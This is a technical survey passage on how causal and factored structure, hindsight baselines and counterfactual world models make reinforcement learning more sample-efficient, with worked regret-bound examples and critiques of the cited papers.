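### Ten machines in a ring

Osband and Van Roy give the example of a production line where each machine is affected only by its direct neighbours. Suppose the line is closed into a ring of ten machines, each of which is good, worn or broken. At each step, the agent sets each machine's service switch to on or off. A machine's next condition depends on its current condition, the current conditions of its two neighbours, and its own switch.

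With 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 actions, a full table of state-action pairs has 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 entries. The factored model needs only 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 rows per machine, or 540 rows for all ten. If a step takes one minute, trying every entry of the full table once takes at least 115 years. The factored agent fills in one row per machine at each step, so it could in principle see every row in 54 minutes. In practice it would take longer, because the agent can't set the machines' conditions at will.

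Tian and colleagues later tightened the bounds by removing the factor √K and reducing the dependence on the horizon. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) then removed a factor of √m. Every bound in the table below is a multiple of √(HT), so we list only the multiplier for the ring. We assume that rewards are known and at most 1 per step.

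| Bound | Multiplier | Value for the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound with no known structure | √(SA) | 7,776 |
| Upper bound, Osband and Van Roy | √H × 10 × √(54 × 3) | 127 × √H |
| Upper bound, Tian and colleagues | 10 × √54 | 73 |
| Upper bound, Chen and colleagues | √(10 × 54) | 23 |
| Lower bound with the graph known | √54 | 7.3 |

The best upper bound on regret is about 335 times smaller than the limit for an agent that knows of no structure. Average regret per step falls as 1/√T, so under these bounds the number of steps needed to reach a given average regret differs by the square of that ratio, about 112,000 (60,466,176 / 540).

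These ratios leave out constants and logarithms, which can be large. With ten-step episodes, Osband and Van Roy's full formula exceeds the total available reward until about 11 billion steps have passed. The bounds show how regret grows with problem size but are poor forecasts of how long learning takes. The lower bound in the first row applies to the worst-case MDP of that size, which need not be a ring.

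### How far the factored bounds could still fall

The last row of the table comes from a theorem of Tian and colleagues. The theorem applies if each variable has at least three values and depends on itself and on some part of the action, as in the ring. So for some ring of this kind, every algorithm has regret of order at least √(54HT), even if it knows the graph and the rewards. Chen and colleagues prove a bound of the same order by a different construction. When all scopes are the same size, this lower bound is smaller than their upper bound by a factor of √m, or about 3.2 for ten machines.

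No single formula covers every graph. If the switches affected neither the machines nor the rewards, all policies would be equally good and regret would be zero, no matter how large the scopes were. Tian and colleagues' hard cases also require a variable that can influence its own future, directly or through other variables, so that an early mistake has lasting effects. They leave the full analysis of arbitrary graphs open.

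### Large sets of actions

The ring's action splits into ten switches with local effects, but many actions don't split this way. A change in lifestyle, for example, may affect every organ in a patient's body. A factored learner still has to try each such action separately.

Causal bandits, which Lattimore and others studied in 2016, also let an agent share experience between actions. Each action is an intervention on variables in a causal graph that also includes the reward. Suppose a heating system has 1,024 settings, but comfort depends only on whether the room ends up cold, mild or hot. If the agent knows how likely each setting is to produce each temperature, it has to learn only three average rewards, one for each temperature. When one setting makes the room mild, the resulting reward helps the agent estimate the value of every other setting that might do the same.

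Lu, Meisami and Tewari (2021), in *Causal Markov Decision Processes*, extend this idea to sequences of decisions. One of their examples is a company that chooses the features of its marketing emails, such as content and time of day. These affect purchases only through a few key variables, such as the customer's interest, which the company can observe but not set. Writing z for the values of the key variables,

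P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, z) P(z | s, a)

where the sum is over all values of z. Their algorithm counts how often each pair of state and z leads to each next state. It calculates an optimistic value for each pair, adding a larger bonus to pairs it has seen less often. It then averages these values using P(z | s, a) to score each action, and takes the action with the highest score.

The regret is of order HS√(ZT), where Z is the number of possible values of z. The number of actions does not appear, but the learner receives a lot in advance:

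- the list of available interventions
- which variables are the key ones
- the probability P(z | s, a) for every state, action and value of z
- the rewards, which the proof takes as known for simplicity

The third item is a table with SA rows. Ten email features with three settings each give 59,049 actions, so with ten customer states the learner starts with 590,490 probability distributions. The theorem doesn't include the experience needed to obtain them. Lu and colleagues leave learning this information together with the MDP to future work.

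Lu and colleagues write that their algorithm outperforms standard ones as long as Z is no larger than A. Their bounds do not support this. The best tabular bound, which they also quote, is √(HSAT), and

HS√(ZT) < √(HSAT) only if A > HSZ

Suppose the email example has two key variables with three values each, so Z is 9, and episodes last five steps. With 10 customer states, HSZ is 450 and the causal bound is about 11 times smaller than the tabular bound. The tabular bound becomes the smaller one when there are more than 1,312 customer states, even though the company still has 59,049 actions and only nine values of z.

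The extra factors of H and S may come from the method of proof. The bonus is large enough to cover errors in the whole distribution over next states, and a finer analysis by Tian and colleagues removed a similar excess in factored MDPs. Lu and colleagues' first simulation also suggests that the extra factors come from the proof. It had five-step episodes, eight states, eight values of z and at most 64 actions, so HSZ was 320. The theory does not guarantee a gain at these sizes, yet the causal algorithm had clearly lower regret than the tabular one over 5,000 episodes. However, the causal algorithm started with the true values of P(z | s, a).

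The two kinds of structure can also be combined. In the same simulation, an algorithm that used both the key variables and the factored state had the lowest regret.

### What the savings require

The factored algorithms need to know the graph. An unnecessary arrow only slows learning. If the graph wrongly included one more machine in a scope, the number of rows for that variable would triple. A missing arrow is worse. Suppose a machine breaks down with probability 0.1 when its neighbour is working and 0.5 when its neighbour is broken, and the graph leaves out this arrow. If the neighbour is broken a quarter of the time, the agent learns a single rate of 0.2. More data make the agent more confident in this rate, which is wrong whether the neighbour is working or broken.

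Scopes also have to be small, because the number of rows grows exponentially with their size. For the ring:

| What affects each machine's next condition | Rows in the factored model |
|---|---|
| Its own condition and switch | 60 |
| Also one neighbour on each side | 540 |
| Also two neighbours on each side | 4,860 |
| All ten conditions and its own switch | 1,180,980 |
| All ten conditions and all ten switches | 604,661,760 |

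In the last row, each machine has its own copy of the original table, so the total is ten times the original size and nothing is saved.

Planning can still be very slow even with a small, accurate model. Osband and Van Roy note that finding the best policy for a factored MDP may take exponentially long in general, and their algorithms assume a planner that can find an approximately optimal one. On the ring, one machine's condition affects three machines at the next step, five at the step after, and all ten after five steps. The value of servicing one machine can therefore depend on the condition of the entire ring, even though every direct influence is local. Tian and colleagues plan over the full set of states, so on the ring their agent would need few samples but trillions of calculations for each planning run. Good approximate planners exist for many factored problems, but they have no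 general guarantee.

### When the graph is partly unknown

*Exploiting Causal Graph Priors with Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi et al., 2023) studies an agent that knows only some of the arrows in the causal graph. A doctor, for instance, may know that diabetes affects glucose levels without knowing everything else that does. The paper's algorithm, C-PSRL, adds a level to posterior sampling. At the start of each episode, it draws a graph that includes all the known arrows, then draws transition probabilities that fit the graph. It plans and acts as in ordinary posterior sampling, then updates its beliefs about the graph and the probabilities.

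Suppose there are d state variables, and D variables once we include those that make up the action. Each takes N values and has at most p parents, meaning variables with an arrow into it. The agent knows at least η parents of each state variable in advance. After E episodes, the regret is of order

(H^(5/2) N^(1+p/2) d + √(H × 2^(D−η))) √E

The first term comes from learning the transition probabilities, and the second comes from learning the graph. Each additional known parent reduces the second term by a factor of √2.

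The exponential in the second term comes from a generous estimate of how many sets of parents are possible. In the ring, D is 20 and each machine has four parents (three conditions and one switch). There are only 6,196 ways to choose up to four parents from 20 variables, or 172 if the agent already knows that a machine's own condition and switch matter. With H = 10, the first term is about 85,000 and the second about 3,200, or about 250 if we use the exact count. According to this bound, an agent that doesn't know the graph needs little extra experience, because learning the probabilities takes far more than learning the graph.

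This result assumes that the agent knows the maximum number of parents, that the known arrows are correct, and that the agent plans exactly. The regret is again an average over the starting distribution. Mutti and colleagues leave the effect of wrong prior knowledge to future work.

Their simulations agree with the theory. They generated random factored MDPs with nine binary variables, three of them describing the action, and revealed two parents of each state variable. Over 500 episodes, C-PSRL had much lower regret than posterior sampling without a graph, and came close to a version that knew the full graph. In a task where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, both C-PSRL and the version without a graph learned a good policy on a 3 × 3 grid. On a 5 × 5 grid, the version without a graph was still losing reward at a steady rate after 400 episodes, while C-PSRL had found a good policy.

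An agent can also use what it has learned of a graph to decide what to try next. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*, consider tasks in which the agent receives a reward only after reaching a series of subgoals. To make a pickaxe, for example, it must first obtain wood and stone. Once the agent can reliably reach a subgoal, it can bring it about at will and see what becomes possible, which amounts to an intervention. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

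1. Choose a subgoal the agent can already reach, and add it to the set under test.
2. Play many times, bringing about the subgoals in the set, and record what happens.
3. Estimate from these records which subgoals depend on which.
4. Train the agent to reach any subgoal whose requirements are now all in the set.

The targeted version chooses the subgoal with the largest estimated effect on the final goal, or the one on the cheapest apparent route to it. The baseline chooses at random. Khorasani and colleagues count the training cost in observed steps, so their results are not regret bounds. For n subgoals:

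| Structure of the subgoals | Targeted choice, at most of order | Random choice, at least of order |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with b branches at each node | b log² n | b n² |
| Random graph with density set by c, between 0 and 1 | n^(4/3 + 2c/3) log n | n² |

In a tree, a single path of about log n subgoals leads to the final goal. A random learner also explores dead ends, and each subgoal it adds lengthens later rounds because the agent must keep achieving every subgoal in the set. In random graphs, the advantage is greatest when connections are few, and the two bounds meet as c approaches 1.

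The proof assumes that step 3 never makes a mistake about which subgoals have become reachable, but in practice it does. In a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the method's estimated graph had 12.3 errors on average, about half of them missing arrows and half superfluous ones, compared with 19.8 for an earlier method. Khorasani and colleagues' agent nevertheless learned faster than the existing methods they tested. The theorem has a narrower scope than this experiment because both of its learners discover the graph. It therefore measures the benefit of choosing experiments well, not the benefit of having a graph.

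### How much of the saving is causal

The factored bounds depend on the product formula for P(s′ | s, a), which means that a machine's next condition is conditionally independent of everything else given the variables in its scope. The proofs do not require the arrows to represent causes.

Suppose a hidden wobble in a shaft, different at every step, sets off an alarm and then damages a nearby machine. A factored model with an arrow from the alarm to the machine predicts the damage as well as the observed variables allow, and it needs the same number of rows as a model with a true cause in that place. The mistake matters only if someone disconnects the alarm, because the model would then wrongly predict that the machine is safe. If disconnecting the alarm is one of the agent's actions, the agent can learn the result by trying it, provided the model lets the machine's condition depend on that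 action. Mutti and colleagues state that C-PSRL does not enforce a causal meaning for the arrows it samples. They show that, under further assumptions, it eventually finds a graph that contains all the true causal arrows but may also contain false ones.

Conversely, the method for causal MDPs can fail even when actions influence purchases only through the key variables. Suppose that half of all customers are in the mood to buy. Email 1 interests everyone, email 0 interests only those in the mood, and a customer buys if interested and in the mood. The emails affect purchases only through interest, but interested customers who received email 0 always buy, while those who received email 1 buy half the time. If the company sends both emails equally often and pools the data, it finds that two-thirds of interested customers buy. It then predicts a purchase rate of 2/3 for email 1 and 1/3 for email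 0, although the true rate is 1/2 for both. The formula fails because the hidden mood affects both interest and purchases, so the purchase is not independent of the email given interest.

Causal knowledge can still be a good reason to believe in an independence. People often know how a machine works before they have any data on it, and a graph is a convenient way to write this down. They may also know the equations, which can save more than the graph. Chen and colleagues consider an agent with a limited budget for each of several resources. With two resources and 100 possible levels of each, a learner that treats every combination of budgets as a separate state multiplies its regret by about 100. Treating the budgets as separate variables reduces this factor to about 14. If the agent also knows that the remaining budget is the old budget minus the amount used, it only has to learn how much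 is used, and the factor is about 1.4.

Causal arrows save further experience when part of the environment changes, as when the ship in the scurvy example changed its provisions. If an engineer replaces one machine in the ring with a different model, an agent with a causal graph has to relearn only that machine's 54 rows, rather than all 60,466,176 entries of the full table. The regret bounds don't include this benefit because they assume the MDP stays the same.

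## Experiments that use hindsight to separate an action's effect from luck

The regret bounds in the previous section measure how much regret an agent avoids by sharing experience between states or actions. An agent can also learn more from a single episode if it can tell how much of the result was luck, meaning environmental noise that its action did not influence. To do this, it has to work out what reward another action would have earned under the same noise. This is a hindsight counterfactual question, which an agent cannot answer by counting frequencies in its own experience.

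### The policy gradient and its baseline

Most of the experiments below use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from stored values. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in state s and depends on adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network. For a single decision in a fixed state, the average return is J = Σ π(a) Q(a), where Q(a) is the average return from action a. Since ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a),

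∇J = Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) Q(a) = E[G z]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, G is the return the agent receives, and z = ∇log π(a) is the score of the action it took. Moving θ in the direction of the score makes that action more likely. The agent can estimate the gradient by acting many times, multiplying each return by the score of the action taken, and averaging the products. This method, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. In episodes with more than one step, the agent adds up one such term per step, and each term counts only the rewards that come after that step's action.

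If every return is close to 1,000, this rule makes every action the agent tries more likely, and the differences between actions show up only after a lot of averaging. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b:

∇J = E[(G − b) z]

The baseline does not change the average as long as it is independent of the action, given the state. In that case E[b z] = E[b] E[z], and the average score is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1:

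E[z] = Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0

The estimate is then unbiased, meaning its average is the true gradient. The standard baseline is the value of the state, which the agent could have calculated before acting. A baseline that depends on the action can bias the estimate. In the extreme case where b = G, every update is zero and the agent learns nothing.

### What shared luck is worth

Subtracting the state's value from the return doesn't remove luck, because that value is the same in lucky and unlucky episodes. Suppose action A earns 1 more than action B, and luck with a standard deviation of 10 is added to both. If we try each action once, with independent luck, the difference between the two returns has a variance of 10² + 10² = 200. The average difference over n such pairs therefore has a standard error of √(200/n). For the effect of 1 to equal two standard errors, the standard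 error must be 0.5, which takes 800 pairs.

If both actions have the same luck, the difference is (luck + 1) − luck = 1, so one pair is enough. If each action also has its own luck with a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the difference is 2, and 8 pairs are enough.

In a simulator, an experimenter can compare different actions under the same luck by resetting the state and replaying the same random numbers. An agent in the real world can't go back, so it has to infer the luck from what it observed.

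### Replaying old episodes with a new policy

*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) used hindsight to produce better simulated training data. Its algorithm, counterfactually guided policy search, infers the noise behind a recorded episode, then simulates how the episode would have gone with that noise under a new policy. An ordinary model-based learner instead draws the noise from a learned distribution, which may match the real one poorly.

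The experiments use a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes three boxes onto three targets in a 10 × 10 grid and can't pull them. Episodes last 50 steps. At each step, every tile independently appears empty with probability 0.9, whatever is on it. A single observation therefore hides most of the level, but the chance that a given wall stays hidden for all 50 steps is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%.

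The noise in this task is the starting level. Realistic levels are hard to generate because they must be solvable, and one misplaced wall can make a level impossible. Buesing and colleagues first estimated how well three policies would do, using episodes recorded from an agent that moved at random. When their model generated levels from scratch, the levels were often unsolvable and the estimates were far off. The estimates improved as the model used more steps of each recorded episode, and were accurate when it used all 50. Importance sampling, which reweights the recorded returns and needs no model, had a relative error above 0.8 for all three policies because the random agent behaved very differently from them.

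In the learning experiment, 64 copies of the agent collected real episodes. For each episode, the algorithm inferred one level and simulated ten new attempts at it, with some help from a pre-trained expert. It outperformed a version that invented levels and a version that inferred them from the first observation alone. It also outperformed a model-free learner with the same amount of real data. That comparison is less informative because Buesing and colleagues gave their algorithm the exact rules of the game, which the model-free learner lacked, and trained the inference model on the true hidden levels.

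Learning from inferred noise might seem to favour the kinds of luck that happened to produce the recorded outcomes. It does not if the model is correct. Let u be the noise, a the recorded action and y its outcome. Averaged over outcomes, the inferred noise has its original distribution:

Σ P(y | a) P(u | a, y) = P(u | a) = P(u)

The last step holds because the noise is independent of the action. Buesing and colleagues prove a general version of this result, so with a perfect model their method and ordinary simulation give the same results on average. Hindsight helped in Sokoban because the agent did not need a good model of how levels arise.

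### Hindsight without a model

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, put hindsight into the baseline instead. In their example, Alice joins a soccer game with strangers. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and they win. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, REINFORCE makes everything Alice did more likely. The usual baseline doesn't help. It is 0, because Alice knew nothing about Megan before the game and expected to win half the time. After the game she knows how good Megan is, and a baseline that uses this knowledge might be 0.9, so Alice's actions would get a credit of only 0.1.

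Such a baseline uses information from the future, so it is safe only if the hindsight information Φ is independent of the action given X, what the agent knew when it acted. Megan's skill meets this condition, but the number of goals she scored does not if it depended on Alice's passes. Poor passes would then mean fewer goals and a lower baseline, and Alice would receive too little of the blame. Mesnard and colleagues prove that, when the condition holds, the baseline E[G | X, Φ] leaves the gradient unbiased, and the average squared difference between the return G and the baseline is no larger than with the ordinary state value.

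They also derive a correction for information that does depend on the action, which multiplies the baseline by π(a | X) / P(a | X, Φ). The correction fails if Φ rules out an action that the policy could have taken, and it can add enough variance to cancel the benefit of hindsight. Their main method therefore tries to make Φ independent of the action. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes how the method computes Φ from the recorded states, actions and rewards using a "hindsight network", with an extra training penalty to reduce the information Φ contains about the agent's action. Since a penalty can't guarantee independence, some bias may remain.

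### Counterfactual world models

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) combines a hindsight baseline with a counterfactual world model. An ordinary world model predicts the next state from only a state and an action. The counterfactual model also receives a recorded transition, and it predicts what the next state would have been with the same noise. Kim and colleagues compare the ordinary model to an image generator and the counterfactual model to an image editor.

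Editing a recorded outcome can be easier than predicting one from scratch. In a game where obstacles appear at random, an ordinary model has to learn which obstacles are likely to come next, whereas a counterfactual model can copy the obstacle from the recording and change only the player's position. Kim and colleagues compare a counterfactual model trained on N pairs of transitions, each pair sharing its noise, with an ordinary model trained on 2N separate transitions. If one of M candidate counterfactual models is correct, the counterfactual model's expected error is at most (1 + ln M)/N on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of how complicated the noise is.

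The ordinary model must also learn the noise distribution. At the first step of an episode, its worst-case error is larger than the counterfactual model's if the outcome can reveal at least 34(1 + ln M) different noise values, where M is the number of candidate models, and there are at least that many pairs. With 1,000 candidate models, both minimums are about 269. The comparison is for the least favourable noise distribution, so an ordinary model may still learn quickly in a particular environment.

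The learning algorithm, REINFORCE Look Back or RLB, works as follows:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and record the trajectory.
2. At a recorded state, start m − 1 imagined branches. In each branch, draw new actions from the policy and predict each next state with the counterfactual model, using the recorded transition from the same time step.
3. Add up the rewards in the real trajectory and in each branch.
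4. For each of these m trajectories, use the average return of the other m − 1 as the baseline.
5. Multiply each return minus its baseline by the score of that trajectory's first action, and average the results.
6. Repeat for the other recorded states, add up the terms, and update the policy.

An older method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), uses the same baseline but samples the luck separately for each trajectory. Suppose m is 4, shared luck adds 50 to every return, and two of the trajectories take an action that adds 1 more. The returns are 51, 51, 50 and 50. The better action gets a weight of 51 − 50.33 = 0.67 and the worse one gets −0.67, and these weights would be the same if the luck subtracted 50 instead. With independent luck, as in RLOO, the returns might be 51, 38, 62 and 47, and the second trajectory would get a weight of −15.3 even though it took the better action.

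Kim and colleagues prove that RLB is unbiased if the counterfactual predictions are exact, the branches draw their actions with fresh randomness, and the environment's noise is independent from step to step and unaffected by the policy. Each branch, taken on its own, then behaves like an ordinary run of the policy, by the same averaging argument as in Sokoban. Knowing the real action also doesn't help predict a branch's return, so the baseline meets the independence condition without a penalty.

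### When shared luck makes learning worse

Whether RLB reduces variance depends on how luck and action combine. For given noise, let V be the average return over the actions the policy might take. Kim and colleagues define σ_luck as the standard deviation of V, which measures luck that affects all actions alike. After subtracting V from the return, they define σ_inter as the largest standard deviation that the noise still causes for any fixed choice of actions. It measures how much the effect of an action depends on the noise. RLB has no more variance than RLOO whenever

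σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(m + 4)) σ_inter

For m = 4, luck has to be at least 3.8 times as large as the interaction. The threshold is higher against REINFORCE with a perfect state-value baseline, which doesn't have to be estimated from the group.

Sharing noise can do harm when the noise decides which action is better. All m trajectories in a group then make the same action look better, even if it's worse on average, whereas independent trajectories would sample several versions of the noise. Kim and colleagues tested this with two actions, a = 1 and a = −1, and the return λw + a(u + 0.2), where u and w are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Without shared luck (λ = 0), RLB's gradient had 3.45 times the variance of RLOO's. The variances were equal at λ = 1.58, as the exact calculation for this example predicts, and at λ = 3 RLB's was 0.35 times RLOO's. The general sufficient condition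 requires a λ of 3.8, which is stricter than necessary here.

The effect on learning was smaller. In a version where the better action had a smaller advantage and there was no shared luck, RLB ended up choosing that action with probability 0.835 and RLOO with probability 0.855. At λ = 3, RLB still reached 0.835, but RLOO fell to 0.790.

### Results in two bandit problems

Kim and colleagues' first full comparison uses a bandit problem adapted from Mesnard and colleagues. The agent sees a whole number c between −10 and 10 and chooses a number a from the same range. The environment adds noise u with standard deviation σ, and the reward is σ² − (c − a − u)². The best choice is a = c, which earns 0 on average. Choosing a number k away from c lowers the average reward by k². With σ = 60, the noise gives the reward a standard deviation of at least 5,000, while the worst possible choice lowers the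 average reward by only 400.

They measured the variance of each method's gradient for a policy that chooses at random, with 256 trials per estimate and m = 4. Relative bias is the size of the bias divided by the size of the true gradient.

| Method | Variance, σ = 0.1 | Variance, σ = 30 | Variance, σ = 60 | Relative bias, σ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with learned baseline | 95.4 | 20,995 | 301,304 | None |
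| Counterfactual credit assignment | 36.8 | 8,465 | 121,238 | 8.70 |
| RLOO, real trials | 70.6 | 18,794 | 268,276 | None |
| RLOO, ordinary world model | 70.5 | 18,539 | 265,281 | 1.79 |
| RLB, true counterfactuals | 70.6 | 1,551 | 5,989 | None |
| RLB, counterfactual world model | 70.6 | 1,551 | 5,987 | 0.003 |

With almost no noise, there is little shared luck, and counterfactual credit assignment has the lowest variance but is already biased. RLB's variance is about 45 times lower than RLOO's at σ = 60. It is about 12 times lower at σ = 30, even though σ_luck is only 2.1 to 2.3 times σ_inter by Kim and colleagues' formulas, well below the ratio of 3.8 in the general condition.

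After 10 million trials at σ = 60, RLB with true counterfactuals earned −25.5 on average over six runs, against −56.9 for RLOO. RLOO was still doing worse than an agent that ignored c and always chose 0, which would earn −36.7. Counterfactual credit assignment learned better than REINFORCE and RLOO when the noise was large, but its results varied a lot between runs. Kim and colleagues, who tested their own reproduction of the method on a modified version of its original task, suspect that the independence penalty makes training unstable.

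With a fixed number of trials, RLB's variance was lowest with groups of 4 to 8. It was nearly three times higher with groups of 64, because larger groups mean fewer independent draws of the noise.

In the second problem, K agents each play their own copy of the bandit, without the added noise, and all receive the same reward, which is minus the sum of everyone's squared errors. For each agent, the other agents' errors are luck. If 60 agents choose at random, this luck has a standard deviation of about 670. It is purely additive, so σ_inter is zero, which is the most favourable case for RLB.

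However, the older method, counterfactual credit assignment, did better than RLB with true counterfactuals when both used the same number of interactions. This version of RLB has to rerun the environment three times for each agent, so one estimate with 60 agents takes 181 interactions. RLB did better only when each agent replaced the reruns with its own counterfactual world model, which reduced the number of interactions per estimate to one.

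That saving depends on paired training data. In both bandits, Kim and colleagues trained the models on outcomes of different actions under identical noise, which they could produce because they controlled the simulator. The single-agent data set, including pairs for validation and testing, took 14,336 trials, far fewer than the 10 million used for learning. With 60 agents, collecting the same number of groups of matched outcomes takes about 437,000 interactions. The main obstacle outside a simulator is that nobody can repeat an event under identical noise.

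### A game without paired data

To avoid paired data, Kim and colleagues used a diffusion model, which generates an image by refining random noise in steps. The model first runs backwards from the frame that followed an action, given that action and the previous frames, to recover starting noise that would reproduce the frame. It then runs forwards from the same noise with a different action. If the model is invertible and its only error is a wrong noise distribution, this error cancels out and the result is an exact counterfactual of some causal model that fits the environment.

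They tested this on Chrome Dino, a browser game in which a dinosaur runs towards cacti and birds. Jumping is almost always right in the original game, so they changed it to make the player jump over cacti and low birds, duck under mid-height birds, and ignore high ones. They trained the diffusion model on 1,000 recorded episodes containing 150,000 decisions. They then trained 15 policies with each method, using different random starts and groups of four trajectories, and tested each policy on 100 episodes. The table gives averages and standard deviations across the 15 runs.

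| Method | Collisions per 100 obstacles | Decisions survived |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, simulator | 7.31 ± 14.21 | 103.6 ± 29.0 |
| RLB, simulator | 3.29 ± 0.36 | 113.9 ± 7.9 |
| RLOO, ordinary world model | 7.89 ± 14.10 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |
| RLB, counterfactual world model | 3.77 ± 1.15 | 109.0 ± 18.9 |

The collision rate with the counterfactual model is less than half the rate with the ordinary one, but the difference between the two means is only about 1.1 standard errors. The ordinary model's collision rate has a standard deviation of 14.10 around a mean of 7.89, which suggests that most runs went fairly well and at least one went very badly. For example, fourteen runs at 4.3% and one at 59% would give almost the same figures. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that RLB avoids occasional failed runs than that it improves a typical run.

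Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used model-free method, matched RLB in the same game without using a world model or counterfactuals, with a collision rate of 3.27 ± 0.86. In a task where the agent must pick up a key long before it needs it, PPO succeeded 98.1% of the time and RLB 98.2%. In another task, which mixes up the delayed rewards of several decisions, RLB with a counterfactual model reached 99.99% and outperformed every other method, including PPO. RLOO with an ordinary model reached 93.6%.

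The counterfactual model reduced the amount of real experience needed in the dinosaur game. Only one trajectory in each group of four was real, so each run used 320,000 real decisions, plus the 150,000 used to train the model. The simulator versions used 1.28 million. However, the counterfactual model required more computation, taking 75 minutes for 100 updates, compared with 7 to 8 minutes for the simulator versions.

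The theory requires the recovered noise to be independent of the action, but Kim and colleagues found that it wasn't. A classifier given the noise identified which of the three actions the player had taken with 98% accuracy. However, this information didn't seem to reach the imagined frames. A classifier given those frames identified the player's action 53.4% of the time, no better than one given only the previous frame and the new action (54.8%). The measured bias of the gradient was also small.

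### Many causal models fit the same data

A more basic objection is that the right counterfactual may be impossible to learn. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four possible next states:

| Next state | Probability under action a | Probability under action a′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
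| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The agent took action a and reached state 2, and we want to know where a′ would have led. Suppose the environment draws a number between 0 and 1 and divides this range into intervals, one for each state, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Reaching state 2 under a means that the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under a′ these numbers belong to state 3, so a′ would have led to state 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the same numbers belong to state 4. Both orders give exactly the probabilities in the table, so they cannot be told apart with any amount of data.

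Oberst and Sontag consider the first answer unintuitive, because switching to a′ makes state 3 less likely and leaves state 2 as likely as before. They propose a condition called counterfactual stability that excludes it by allowing the outcome to change only to a state whose probability has grown by a larger factor than the observed state's. Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It draws a separate random number for each state from a Gumbel distribution, adds the logarithm of the state's probability, and picks the state with the largest total. Switching to a′ leaves state 2's total unchanged, lowers state 3's and raises state 4's, so only state 4 can overtake state 2. The agent would still have reached state 2 with probability 0.77, and would have reached state 4 with probability 0.23.

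This third answer also rests on an assumption that data can't test. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) instead calculates the range of answers across all causal models that fit, and also allows for errors in the estimated probabilities. Without further assumptions, the ranges tend to be very wide. In the example above, the probability that a′ would have led to state 2, 3 or 4 could be anything from 0 to 1 for each state. The paper therefore assumes counterfactual stability and a related monotonicity condition, under which observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual.

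Physics sometimes justifies the stronger assumption that a disturbance would have added the same amount to the outcome under a different action. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), a separate paper that uses the same term, estimates the other action's outcome by taking the observed outcome, adding an ordinary model's prediction for the other action, and subtracting its prediction for the action taken. Suppose the model predicts that a boat will travel 10 metres on one heading and 12 on another. If the boat takes the first heading and a current holds it back to 7 metres, the estimate for the second is 7 + 12 − 10 = 9. This is accurate over short periods when the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. In four simulators, the correction raised the explained share of variance in the true counterfactual outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96%. It fails when the disturbance scales the action's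 effect. Suppose a worn motor delivers half of every command, while the model predicts 80% on average. A command of 10 then produces 5 where the model predicted 8. For a command of 20, the correction gives 5 + 16 − 8 = 13, but the true answer is 10.

### Why the gradient can survive the wrong counterfactual

Kim and colleagues reply that RLB doesn't need the true causal model. Any model that gives the right transition probabilities, with independent noise at each step, leaves the gradient unbiased. An action's average effect depends only on the average return of each action. These averages are the same in all such models, which differ only in which outcomes they pair together.

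For example, if both buttons on the two-button machine from the first section always give the same result, the difference between them is 0 in every round. If exactly one button pays each time, the difference is 1 or −1 with equal probability, which also averages 0. A learner that assumes the wrong version therefore still finds that neither button is better. But the variance of the difference is 0 in the first version and 1 in the second, compared with 1/2 for two independent rounds. With a poor choice of model, shared noise can therefore produce a higher variance than independent noise.

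How the outcomes are linked may matter little in practice. Kim and colleagues tried four ways of linking them in RiverSwim, a small task in which the agent swims against a current to reach a large reward. All four gave the correct average gradient to within sampling error. They all roughly halved variance for a nearly optimal policy, but none reduced it consistently for a random one. The final returns were almost the same as with RLOO.

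The reply applies only to models with the right transition probabilities, and a learned model must first learn to approximate them. Kim and colleagues prove that the bias is at most the model's average error in predicting a branch's return, multiplied by the largest possible score. In the single-agent bandit, the bias from an untrained counterfactual model was as large as the gradient. It rose to 1.43 times the gradient partway through training and fell to 0.0025 times the gradient by the end.

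The noise must also be independent from step to step. A hidden condition that lasts across steps, such as the goalie's health in the earlier hockey example, violates this assumption. Kim and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

The reply also doesn't help with particular cases. Oberst and Sontag designed their model to help doctors review individual patients for whom a learned policy recommends a different treatment. Models that agree on every average can still make opposite predictions about whether a particular patient who died would have lived.

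The same problem affects a learner that uses hindsight to pick the best action in each past episode, instead of averaging over actions drawn from its policy. If exactly one button pays each time, this learner finds a winning button in every round and concludes that it could earn 1 per round. It would conclude 1/2 if both buttons always gave the same result, even though the data are the same in both cases. No policy can earn more than 1/2 in either case, because the agent can't see the coin before it presses.

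## Experiments that recombine past experience using causal structure

The hindsight methods in the previous section keep the random events of a recorded episode and change the action. A learner can also get more out of a record by separating it into parts that did not affect each other. If a robot pushes one cube while a second cube lies out of reach, the record shows how the first cube responds to a push and that the second stays put. Both facts still hold if the second cube is elsewhere on the table, as long as it is out of the way. The learner can therefore change the second cube's position in the record and treat the result as new experience. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) turned this idea into an algorithm called CoDA.

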